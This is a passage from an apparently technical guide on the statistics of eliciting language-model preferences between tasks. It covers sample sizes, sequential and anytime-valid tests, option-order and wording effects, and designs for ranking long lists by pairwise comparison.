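Asking for 90% power instead of 80% changes the shorthand above to $2.63/(p-0.5)^2$. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined how common close pairs are in a parallel case, where people compare answers from two chatbots and pick the better one. Lee measured the margin, the distance of the preference rate from one half, for 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments each on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts, and for 15 pairs on MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts.

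| Pairs of models | Margin | Judgments needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, median | 0.321 | 26 |
| Chatbot Arena, closest quarter begins at | 0.190 | 73 |
| Chatbot Arena, closest tenth begins at | 0.082 | 395 |
| MT-Bench, median | 0.285 | 32 |
| MT-Bench, closest quarter begins at | 0.187 | 75 |
| MT-Bench, closest tenth begins at | 0.047 | 1,175 |

Half the pairs need only about thirty judgments, while the closest ones need hundreds or thousands. Lee also notes that clear-cut comparisons tend to get more judgments on Chatbot Arena, so his sample probably contains fewer near-ties than a random set of pairs. We have no reason to expect the same margins when a language model chooses between tasks, but any long list is likely to contain some adjacent items that are hard to rank.

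Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and using the margin it shows to estimate how many the full study needs. In his example, a rate of 56% in 50 judgments implies about 731. That estimate is less certain than it looks, because 28 answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 69%. If the true rate were 69%, fewer than a hundred judgments would be enough, but if it were 50%, no number would be. A pilot can therefore identify the easy pairs, but it can't reliably estimate how many judgments the hard ones need. For hard pairs, it is safer to decide in advance on the smallest preference worth detecting and plan for enough judgments to detect it.

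Lee argues that when a study finds no significant preference, the likely explanation is often that the study was too small, and the evaluator should not report the two options as equal. The same applies when a model splits its answers five to five, because the 95% interval for $p$ runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, which leaves room for a strong preference in either direction.

No number of trials can show that $p$ is exactly 0.5, since 0.5001 would produce practically the same answers. An evaluator can only show that $p$ is close to one half, and has to say how close. Suppose anything between 0.45 and 0.55 counts as practical indifference. The standard method tests two hypotheses, that $p$ is 0.45 or less and that $p$ is 0.55 or more, and claims indifference only if it rejects both at the 5% level. If $p$ really is one half and the evaluator wants to succeed 80% of the time, then with $m$ as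 the permitted distance,

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2}{4m^2}$$

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level, and the 1.282 corresponds to a 10% chance on each side that the observed share strays too far. With $m=0.05$, the formula gives about 860 trials, compared with 783 to detect a preference of 0.55 and ten or twelve to detect one of 0.9. Reducing $m$ to 0.02 raises the number to about 5,400.

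The number of trials needed also rises if the model is only nearly indifferent. With $p=0.52$, as for proofreading against summarising, it takes about 1,700 trials to show that $p$ lies within 0.05 of one half, and about 4,900 to show that it lies above one half. An evaluator with 5,000 trials could reasonably report both that the model prefers proofreading and that the preference is too small to matter.

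### Stopping early

These numbers assume that the evaluator fixes $n$ in advance. Running trials one at a time and stopping as soon as the result is significant produces more false positives, because each check is another chance for an indifferent model to show a preference by luck. If the evaluator checks after every trial, up to twenty, and stops at the first result that would pass the exact test at that number, an indifferent model shows a "preference" in 10.7% of experiments, compared with 4.1% when the evaluator tests once after twenty trials. With no limit on the number of trials, a false positive is eventually certain.

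Some early stopping is harmless. Under the nine-out-of-ten rule, an evaluator can stop after nine identical answers, because the tenth can't change the verdict.

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) showed how to stop early without inflating the error rate. His test compares two values of $p$, for example 0.5 and 0.7, by tracking the ratio of the answers' probability under 0.7 to their probability under 0.5. The ratio starts at 1. Each debugging answer multiplies it by $0.7/0.5=1.4$, and each copying answer multiplies it by $0.3/0.5=0.6$. For a 5% chance of wrongly concluding 0.7 and a 20% chance of wrongly concluding 0.5, the evaluator stops and concludes 0.7 when the ratio reaches $0.8/0.05=16$, or 0.5 when it falls to $0.2/0.95\approx0.21$. Nine debugging answers in a row cross the upper limit.

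Wald's sequential test takes about 23 trials on average if $p$ is 0.7 and about 15 if it is 0.5, according to his approximations. A one-sided test of fixed length with the same error rates takes 37. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test of the same two hypotheses with these error rates needs fewer trials on average.

The test can mislead when the true $p$ is neither 0.5 nor 0.7. If $p$ is 0.6, the test still stops after about 25 trials on average, and it ends in favour of 0.5 about two times in three. That result means only that 0.5 fits the answers better than 0.7 does, so it is not evidence that the model is indifferent.

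*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used Wald's test to decide when a language model had answered a question often enough to accept its most common answer. With this method, OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting matched the 90% accuracy it reached with a fixed 40 samples on a set of competition mathematics problems, and used 85% fewer tokens. Much of the saving came from stopping on weak evidence that no answer was dominant. This is sensible when the aim is a right answer, since the model mostly got those questions wrong anyway, but when ranking preferences it would mislabel many mild preferences as ties.

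When a pair is close, it is better to report that there were too few samples to settle it. *BARS* (2026) builds this into the sampling procedure, which either names the majority answer with a stated limit on its error rate or reports that it cannot do so within the permitted number of samples. Its analysis assumes that one answer is the most probable, so a report of failure should not be read as indifference either.

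Wald's method requires the evaluator to follow a stopping rule set out beforehand. As *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains, newer "anytime-valid" methods drop this requirement and allow the evaluator to stop at any moment, for any reason. For a single pair, one such method needs only the number of trials $n$ and the number of debugging answers $k$:

$$E_n=\frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

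This is the ratio from Wald's test with one half as the comparison, averaged over every possible $p$ from 0 to 1. If the model is indifferent, the probability that $E_n$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks the results. Eight unanimous answers give 28, which is enough to settle the pair, but seven give only 16. With one dissenting answer, it takes eleven out of twelve. When the answers are unanimous, an evaluator who checks along the way therefore needs two more trials than the six required by the fixed test.

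Molitor and colleagues developed methods of this kind for surveys in which people choose between profiles, such as those of political candidates. In their comparisons with fixed designs, their methods frequently had more than a 50% chance of stopping early, and the average saving was often more than 25%. They also describe a rule that stops once the interval around an estimate is narrow enough, whether or not it excludes zero. This rule suits near-ties because it gives a usable estimate even when there is no preference to detect.

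### Repeats at temperature zero

Repeating a question can't remove a bias that its wording gives to every answer. At temperature zero, repeats also add almost no information, because the model gives the same letter whether its preference is slight or strong. Thirty identical answers then amount to roughly one observation. The rule of three would still put $p$ above 0.90, but that bound applies only to answers at temperature zero.

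Longer answers vary more. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and in total there were 80 different answers. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

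A one-letter answer leaves much less room for such drift than a written chain of reasoning does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning. The resulting differences between repeats reflect the server's hardware and workload, so an evaluator has no reason to treat how often each answer appears as a measure of how strongly the model prefers an option.

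Evaluators can't always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 did not let users set it. In such cases, the trials estimate $p$ at the provider's setting.

### Reading the probability directly

If an evaluator can read the model's token probabilities, a single query can replace the repeats. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model gives "A" a probability of 0.66 and "B" a probability of 0.22 as its next token. Among trials where it answers "A" or "B", it would choose "A" with probability $0.66/(0.66+0.22)=0.75$. Estimating that probability to within two percentage points from sampled answers would take about 1,800 trials. The softmax formula can also convert it to any other temperature, giving 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5, for example.

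This shortcut works only if the next token is the answer. A chat model may open with "I" or "Sure", or decline to choose, and the probabilities of the two letters then describe an answer it would rarely have given. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written answers of models trained to follow instructions and found that the two often disagreed, particularly on sensitive questions that a model is likely to refuse. The first-token method was also more sensitive to the prompt's format. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that reading probabilities made sense for earlier models such as GPT-3, which were poor at following instructions and might not have written a usable answer.

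Both papers tested models that are now old, and a current model told to answer with one letter may well comply every time. An easy check is whether the probabilities of the two letters add up to nearly 1 and whether a few dozen sampled answers split in roughly those proportions.

The shortcut fails for a different reason when a model reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled the choice before the model reaches the letter, so the letter's probability may be 0.99 after one chain of reasoning and 0.01 after another. The choice probability for the prompt is the average of the letter's probability over all the chains the model might have written. An evaluator can estimate that average only by sampling many chains, and if each one ends in near-certainty, this takes as many trials as counting the answers.

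## Spreading trials over option order, wording and answer format

Suppose an evaluator asks a model a thousand times, always with the same prompt, whether it would rather debug a program or proofread a cover letter. The model picks debugging in 42% of trials, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 45%, so it seems to prefer proofreading. If other wordings would have given debugging 60%, 75% or 90%, with an average of 70% over all wordings, then the model generally prefers debugging. An evaluator who relied on the one prompt would get the direction of the preference wrong despite the narrow interval.

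Real answers also change more between variants than between repeats. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), repeating 493 comparisons unchanged gave a different winner 1.4% of the time. Swapping the two options changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one set of questions and 8.5% in another.

### What another wording is worth

Let $p_j$ be the choice probability under wording $j$, and $p$ the average over all wordings. If we count each answer as 1 for debugging and 0 for proofreading, the variance of a single answer splits into two parts:

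$$p(1-p)=\tau^2+\overline{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

The first part, $\tau^2$, is the variance of $p_j$ between wordings. The second is the average random variation within a wording. The share of the total variance that comes from wording is $\rho=\tau^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, which is also the correlation between two answers to the same wording. If the model chooses debugging 90% of the time under half the wordings and 50% of the time under the other half, then $p$ is 0.7, $\tau^2$ is 0.04, the total variance is 0.21 and $\rho$ is about 0.19.

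With $m$ wordings and $k$ trials of each, the variance of the overall share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{mk}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

Survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials, each with its own wording, that would be equally informative. With $\rho=0.2$, thirty repeats of one wording have a design effect of 6.8 and are equivalent to about 4 independent trials, while fifteen wordings asked twice each have a design effect of 1.2 and are equivalent to 25. Repeating one wording can never give the equivalent of more than $1/\rho$ independent trials, which is 5 here. At temperature zero, nearly every $p_j$ is 0 or 1, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and the equivalent number of independent trials is close to the number of wordings, however often each is repeated.

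The formula treats the wordings as a random sample of the ones the evaluator cares about. Twenty slightly edited versions of one sentence are a poor sample, and they can't show how the model would choose under a different system prompt.

### Asking in both orders

A pair of options has only two orders, so the evaluator can use both equally often instead of sampling them. This balance matters because many models show a position effect, a tendency to pick the option in a given place or with a given label regardless of its content. If a model always answers "A", it appears certain to prefer whichever task is option A when only one order is used, but averaging over both orders gives each task 50%.

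Position effects differ greatly between recent models. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Each model answered 960 prompts, which varied the order, labels, scenario, larger sum and deadline. With no deadline, four of the models chose the later payment this often:

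| Model | Later payment listed first | Later payment listed second | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 100% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 92% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 96% | 94% |

Option order accounts for about 63% of the variance in Haiku's answers and less than 1% in Opus's. Haiku chose the later payment 62% of the time, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues call entirely a positional artefact. That slightly overstates the effect of order. Haiku always chose the later payment when it came second, but it also chose it in 23% of the prompts that put it first, which a model that always picked the second option would never do. Haiku leans towards waiting, but usually too weakly to overcome its tendency to pick the second option.

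*DIAL* (2026) separates preference from position effects by adding a position term $b$ to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are then $\theta_i-\theta_j+b$ when $i$ comes first and $\theta_i-\theta_j-b$ when it comes second. Suppose $\theta$ is 1 higher for debugging than for proofreading, and $b$ is 3. Debugging wins 98% of trials when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, an average of 55%. Without the position effect, it would win 73%. Averaging over the two orders therefore identifies the preferred option but understates how strongly the model prefers it.

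Averaging the log-odds avoids this. In the example they are 4 and −2, which average to 1, and a log-odds of 1 corresponds to 73%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) corrects each pair this way. The method works well with token probabilities but fails with small counts, because ten answers out of ten for one option imply infinite log-odds. With sampled answers, it is safer to average the shares or fit the position term across many pairs. A single $b$ for all pairs is a strong assumption, though. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the model leaned towards the second option in one set of questions and hardly at all in the other.

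Balancing the orders removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information. In the example, the evaluator would need nearly 200 trials to detect the preference for debugging with 80% power, compared with about 35 without a position effect.

Swapping two options usually changes both their place and their label, so it can't show which of these changes affects the model's choice. According to *GYROval* (2026), there is evidence that the label matters more, and researchers agree that the bias is substantial but dispute its direction. Neither telling the model that the order is random nor asking for step-by-step reasoning removes the bias. To separate the effects of place and label, an evaluator can print option B above option A in half the prompts. For ranking the tasks, it is enough that each task appears equally often in every combination of place and label.

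Measuring the position effect once and subtracting it later is risky because the effect can vary between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined 27 runs in which models chose between texts, and the first text's share of choices ranged from 11% to 92%. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

A single trial in each order is also hard to interpret, because the answers can disagree by chance. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. Each version of the question was asked once in each order for all 496 pairs of 32 qualities. Swapping the options changed the winner in 46.2% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 18.8% for GPT-5.6-Terra. On a scale from 0 (position makes no difference) to 1 (the model always picks the same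 position), their position effects were 0.45 and 0.07. Almost all of Sonnet's changes therefore seem to have favoured the same position, while GPT-5.6-Terra's went both ways, as we would expect if many of those pairs were near-ties that the model settled at random.

### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to choose between two options express indifference by always picking the same letter. In their example, GPT-4o answers "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, regardless of which is option A. In both orders, it chooses $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Across many models, averaging both orders also improved a utility model's held-out accuracy.

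Buchanan and Foster provide some support for this. They asked twelve models to choose between two identical investment portfolios. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, put nearly all their probability on one letter. Yet after correction for position, the same models' choices between different portfolios were transitive in 86% to 100% of the tested sets of three. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the position effect appears when options are identical or nearly identical.

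These results show that indifferent models often stick to one letter, but a model with a weak preference can do the same. In the example with a score difference of 1 and a position effect of 3, the model would answer "A" in 98% of trials in one order and 88% in the other. Ten trials in each order would typically produce only one or two "B" answers in total, although the model would pick debugging 73% of the time without the position effect. The better fit doesn't distinguish indifference from a weak preference either, because averaging removes the position effect in both cases.

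A more direct test of indifference is to improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should choose $3,100 over the car. Mazeika and colleagues report only much larger changes, to $1,000 and $10,000, so we don't know how wide the range of amounts is over which GPT-4o always answers "A".

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested, shows why this matters. It always took the early payment with a deadline of six months and the later one with a deadline of ten years. With deadlines of one, two or five years, it picked whichever payment was listed first in at least 94% of cases. The pattern resembles the car example, but in these middle cases the model was probably failing to use the deadline rather than indifferent between the payments. Only the early payment could arrive before those deadlines, so the options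 were not equally good. Raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 also made almost no difference, though an extra $400,000 should easily tip an indifferent chooser.

An evaluator who sees "always A" should therefore report that the position effect was larger than any preference between the options. To test for indifference in the invented list, they could shorten the copying task from 500 serial numbers to 450 and see whether the model then chooses it in both orders.

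Another approach is to offer "no preference" as an answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did this in *Randomness, Not Representation* to re-examine the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of eleven countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy of countries appeared on a four-point scale without the midpoint. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answer format largely created the apparent preferences.

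Khan and colleagues asked about each pair in both directions, so position effects are unlikely to explain the hierarchy. A model may answer neutrally about the value of human lives because it was trained to hedge, even if it leans one way when it has to choose. An evaluator should therefore report results from the two formats separately, since allowing a neutral answer tests whether the model will state a preference, while forcing a choice tests which way it leans.

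### Languages, phrasings and labels

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on the wording of the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, added typos, and replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with phrasings such as "Which of these choices would you select?" They changed the option labels to pairs such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, and X and Y. They fitted a separate set of scores for each version and reported high correlations between the sets.

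A high correlation still allows many pairs to change order. If the scores from two wordings have a correlation of $r$ and follow a joint normal distribution, the share of pairs that the two wordings rank in opposite orders is

$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

If scores under two wordings have a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of the pairs of tasks (19 of 190) change order between them, and even at 0.99, 4.5% do. These reversals occur mostly among close options. At a correlation of 0.95, tasks a tenth of a standard deviation apart under one wording swap places under the other 41% of the time, compared with less than 2% for tasks a full standard deviation apart. *JEV versus LLMs* reports that, in real data, scores from the two option orders had a correlation of 0.982, but the order still changed the winner in more than 8% of pairs.

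Khan and colleagues found much less stability. They gave five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale in some prompts and asked for a number instead of words in others. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

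The two findings are compatible. If a change of format moves every answer up the scale by the same amount, the average shifts but the correlation stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues also compared outcomes ranging from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness, and few changes of wording would reverse a preference between outcomes that different. Their correlations are some evidence that a ranking can separate the favourite tasks from the least popular ones, but not that it gives the exact order of similar tasks.

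More recent models give mixed results. In the experiment with payments, changing the labels from a and b to x and y rarely mattered when the deadline matched one of the payment dates, but it mattered more for several model families when the deadline was between one and five years. Across eight descriptions of the scenario, some models' preference for the later payment shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed. Yazan compared scores under three changes to the question and found significant shifts in 26 of 384 comparisons. Sixteen of these shifts came from asking about an update to another AI assistant, which is arguably a new question. The comparisons without significant shifts are only weak evidence of stability, because each score used 31 pairs, and many pairs ended in ties for two of the models.

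### Letters, free text and reasons

A one-letter answer is easy to count, but it may not match the choice a model would make if it could write freely. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, first in free text and then in a structured format that forced a choice. Ten of the tasks came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 and ranged from writing a short poem to designing a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The experimenter used five prompt templates and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with "Do nothing" fixed at zero.

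Every task's score had the same sign in both formats, so if a model preferred a task to doing nothing in free text, it also did so in the structured format. But the scores often differed in size, and for some tasks the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The agreement on signs is less impressive because most of the tasks were ones that Claude Opus 4 had strongly liked or disliked.

Part of the difference in size may come from missing answers. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so those tasks' scores depended more on comparisons with harmless ones. Free text also let the models reason before choosing. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning separately by asking models to rate pairs of cover letters that expressed different cultural values, with or without writing an explanation first. Writing an explanation significantly changed the ratings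 on three of the six values, and the largest shift was several times larger than any they found from replacing comparisons with separate ratings.

Averaging over answer formats is riskier than averaging over option orders. We have no reason to prefer either order, but a model may choose in a different way when it gives a quick letter than when it gives a reasoned answer. If the winning task differs between the two formats, an average would hide that. It is better to choose the main format in advance, run a smaller set of trials in the other, and report both results.

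### Dividing a fixed budget

For a fixed number of trials, the design effect is smallest when each trial has a new wording. But new wordings take time to write and check, and an evaluator who never repeats a prompt can't tell whether two answers differ because of the wording or by chance. A practical rule is to ask each wording twice in each option order and use the remaining trials for more wordings.

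Take debugging against proofreading, with 80 trials and an average choice probability of 0.7. Assume that $\rho$ is 0.2 once the orders are balanced.

| Wordings | Repeats in each order | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.4 | 33 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.6 | 50 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.2 | 67 |

Detecting a choice probability of 0.7 with 80% power takes 47 independent trials, so twenty wordings are enough but ten are not. Nine or fewer would not be enough even with unlimited repeats, because each wording counts as at most five independent trials. The evaluator should average the four answers to each wording and calculate the uncertainty from the spread of the twenty averages, since treating the 80 answers as independent would understate it.

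The repeats can also be used to check the assumed value of $\rho$. Two answers to the same prompt disagree with probability $2p_j(1-p_j)$, so half the observed rate of disagreement estimates the variance within prompts. If the two answers disagree for 13 of 40 prompts (twenty wordings in two orders), the variance within prompts is about 0.16 out of a total of 0.21, so $\rho$ is about 0.23. This estimate is conservative because it includes any position effect, which the balanced orders have already cancelled out.

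If preparing a wording costs as much as $c$ trials, the best number of trials per wording is

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{c(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

With $\rho=0.2$, the rule's four trials per wording are optimal if adding a new wording takes as much effort as running four trials. If $\rho$ is only 0.02, the optimum rises to 14, so it would be more efficient to use fewer wordings and repeat each more often. At temperature zero, the 80 trials should cover forty wordings, each asked once in each order.

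## How many comparisons rank a whole list

Settling whether a model prefers debugging to proofreading took 80 trials with twenty wordings. The same plan would take 15,200 trials for all 190 pairs in a list of twenty tasks, and almost ten million for the 124,750 pairs in a list of 500 options. Evaluators can avoid most of these trials by skipping many pairs and running fewer trials on the easy ones.

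### Sorting without errors

If the model's answers always follow one fixed ranking, the evaluator can infer many answers from others by transitivity. Each comparison has two possible results, so $m$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^m$ rankings. There are $n!$ possible rankings of $n$ options, so in the worst case any method needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons. That is 62 comparisons for twenty tasks and about 3,770 for 500 options, which is 3% of the pairs among those 500.

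Binary insertion comes close to this minimum. The evaluator builds the ranking one task at a time, comparing each new task with the middle one on the ranked list, then with the middle one of the half it belongs in, and repeating this until the task's place is found. This takes at most 69 comparisons for twenty tasks and 3,989 for 500 options.

Any ranking method has to compare all 19 pairs of neighbouring tasks directly. If proofreading comes immediately above summarising in the final ranking, no third task lies between them, so the evaluator can't infer their order from other comparisons. The model's preference is probably weakest on these neighbouring pairs.

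### Twenty tasks with noisy answers

Suppose that in the invented list, the model picks the higher of two neighbouring tasks in 60% of trials, and picks the higher one more often when the tasks are further apart. The evaluator asks about each neighbouring pair several times in independent trials, takes the majority answer, and tosses a coin if the answers split evenly.

| Trials per neighbouring pair | Chance that one pair is in the right order | Chance that all nineteen are |
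|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 100 | 98% | 66% |
| 194 | 99.8% | 96% |

A single pair needs 194 trials for 80% power at $p=0.6$. If each of the nineteen neighbouring pairs in a list of twenty gets that many trials, the full order is very likely to be right, but the evaluator would rarely be able to demonstrate it. About four of the pairs would typically fall short of significance at the 5% level, and all nineteen would reach it in only about 1% of experiments.

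The evaluator also doesn't know in advance which tasks are neighbours in the ranking. Testing all 190 pairs 194 times each would take 36,860 trials. Binary insertion with 194 trials per comparison takes at most 13,386 trials and has about the same 96% chance of success, because the majority answer is almost never wrong for tasks that are further apart.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

A lopsided pair doesn't need 194 trials, so it makes sense to let the early answers determine where the later trials go. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) works out how many trials this "active" approach can save. It scores each option by $\tau$, the probability that the option beats another chosen at random. In each round, the paper's algorithm compares every undecided option with a random opponent and updates its win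 rate. The algorithm stops testing an option once the win rates show with enough confidence which group the option belongs in, such as the top five.

As with a single pair, halving the gap quadruples the cost, so placing an option on the right side of a boundary at distance $g$ takes on the order of $1/g^2$ trials. If we number the options from best to worst, finding the top $k$ takes a number of trials proportional to

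$$\sum_{i\le k}\frac{1}{(\tau_i-\tau_{k+1})^2}+\sum_{i>k}\frac{1}{(\tau_k-\tau_i)^2}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Heckel and colleagues also prove that no equally reliable method can do much better, unless some choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) analyses the alternative, in which the evaluator picks random pairs in advance and ranks the options by how many comparisons they win. Finding the top $k$ then takes on the order of $n\log n/(\tau_k-\tau_{k+1})^2$ trials. The gap between the options ranked $k$ and $k+1$ determines how many trials every option gets, including options far from that boundary.

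Suppose the twenty tasks have win rates spaced evenly, $\Delta$ apart. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a fixed design needs $20/\Delta^2$ comparisons to establish each of the following claims. The active design needs fewer for all but the last.

| Claim | Active design, in units of $1/\Delta^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which task comes first | 2.6 |
| Which five tasks come first | 3.0 |
| Top five, middle ten and bottom five | 5.9 |
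| Full order | 20 |

Active choice saves no comparisons on the full order here, because every task has a neighbour at distance $\Delta$. It helps more when a few tasks are close together and the rest are far apart, and in favourable cases it can reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about $n$. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* put the possible saving at 80% of the cost of human feedback. The saving for a language model depends on how its scores are spaced.

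### Linking the options together

An evaluator who skips pairs has to make sure that the remaining ones connect all the options, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. If the evaluator compares programming tasks only with each other, and office tasks only with each other, adding 5 to every programming score would change none of the utility model's predictions for the pairs tested, so the data can't show which group ranks higher.

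An evaluator can connect 500 options with 499 well-chosen pairs, but random selection takes more. If the evaluator picks about 775 of the 124,750 possible pairs at random, Shah and Wainwright's analysis implies that around 22 options will never be compared.

A connected design can still be imprecise. If nineteen pairs form a chain, the estimated score difference between the first and last tasks includes the errors from all nineteen pairs. When every pair is equally uncertain, the variance of that estimate is nineteen times that of a single pair. A few direct comparisons between distant parts of the chain reduce the error considerably.

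If debugging wins every trial, raising its score always improves the fit of a Bradley–Terry model, so its best-fitting score is infinite. The same happens when a group of tasks wins every trial against the rest. This is common at temperature zero, where nearly every pair is unanimous. A small penalty on extreme scores keeps the estimates finite, but it also partly determines the size of the estimated gaps between tasks.

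### What indirect comparisons add

A utility model can estimate the gap between debugging and proofreading from trials that pair each of them with a third task, such as copying. If debugging scores 2 above copying and proofreading scores 1 above copying, debugging should score 1 above proofreading. This indirect estimate combines the uncertainty of two comparisons. When all three tasks are nearly tied and each pair has the same number of trials, it has twice the variance of a direct estimate, so it is as precise as a direct estimate from half that number of trials.

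When an evaluator runs $m$ trials on every pair of twenty nearly tied tasks, any two tasks can also be compared indirectly through each of the other eighteen. Each indirect comparison adds as much precision as $m/2$ direct trials, so the estimated gap between the two tasks is as precise as if the evaluator had run $m+18\times m/2=10m$ direct trials on that pair.

Indirect comparisons help less when the tasks' scores are spread out. The information one trial gives about the score difference is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for 90 to 10 and about 0.01 for 99 to 1. If the invented list follows a Bradley–Terry model with every neighbouring pair at 0.6, indirect comparisons make the evidence on a neighbouring pair equivalent to about five times its direct trials in the middle of the list and three times at the ends. Ten trials on each of the 190 pairs then put two middle neighbours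 in the right order about 92% of the time, against 73% from their ten direct trials alone.

All of this assumes that each task has a single score, whichever task it is compared with. Suppose the language model slightly prefers proofreading to summarising in a direct choice, but summarising does better against the other eighteen tasks. The utility model may then rank summarising higher, and more trials across the list will only make that ranking look more certain.

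Heckel and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters by simulating a Bradley–Terry model of ten items and replacing some of its choice probabilities with random numbers. With even small departures from the model, two existing algorithms could need far more trials to find the best item and pick the wrong one far more often, while the win-counting algorithm kept working. The test somewhat favours win-counting, since it defines the best item as the one with the highest average win rate, which is what that algorithm estimates.

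Heckel and colleagues also prove that assuming a Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian model reduces the number of trials by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Much of the benefit of indirect comparisons therefore comes from pooling results against many opponents, which counting wins also does. The savings can be much larger when choices are nearly unanimous, as they often are in language models. In the extreme case where the answers never vary, sorting finds the best of $n$ items in about $n\log n$ comparisons, while their algorithm needs about $n^2\log n$.

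Counting wins also works only if opponents are chosen at random. Jee and Shaw chose many pairs of closely matched films, and in such a design even the best films may win only slightly more than half the time. An evaluator who chooses pairs this way needs a utility model that accounts for the strength of the opponents.

### Why Elo scores depend on the order of the trials

Some evaluators use Elo scores, a system best known from chess, instead of fitting all the answers at once. The two are closely related, and *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* describes Bradley–Terry as the model underlying Elo scores. After each trial between options $i$ and $j$, Elo updates the score $R_i$ by

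$$R_i\leftarrow R_i+K(s-e),\qquad e=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

where $s$ is 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost, $e$ is the predicted probability of a win, and $K$ sets the size of the step. The other option's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose debugging and proofreading both start at 1,000, with $K=32$, and each wins five of ten trials. If debugging wins the first five and proofreading the last five, debugging finishes at about 975 and proofreading at 1,025, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for proofreading. Reversing the order swaps the scores. Each early win raises debugging's predicted chance of winning, and debugging loses more points for a loss when that chance is higher.

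This recency effect is useful in chess because players improve and decline. A fixed language model with a fresh context for every trial doesn't change, so there is no reason to give its later answers more weight. With $K$ fixed at 32, the rating difference between two equally preferred tasks keeps fluctuating however many trials the evaluator runs, with a standard deviation of about 75 points.

A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the trials together. It finds the scores at which each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number, so the order of the trials doesn't matter. In the example, it gives both tasks the same score. An evaluator with only Elo software can shuffle the trials many times and average the resulting scores, but fitting the Bradley–Terry model is simpler.

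### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues applied many of these methods in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then asked 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, which of two outcomes they would prefer. They sampled each pair ten times in each option order at a temperature of 1, which gives twenty answers per pair.

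They compared 8,965 pairs, or $2N\log_2 N$ for $N=500$. That is 7% of all pairs and about 2.4 times the minimum for error-free sorting. At twenty answers per pair, this took 179,300 trials per model, while testing all pairs would have taken nearly 2.5 million.

Their algorithm chooses the pairs as follows:

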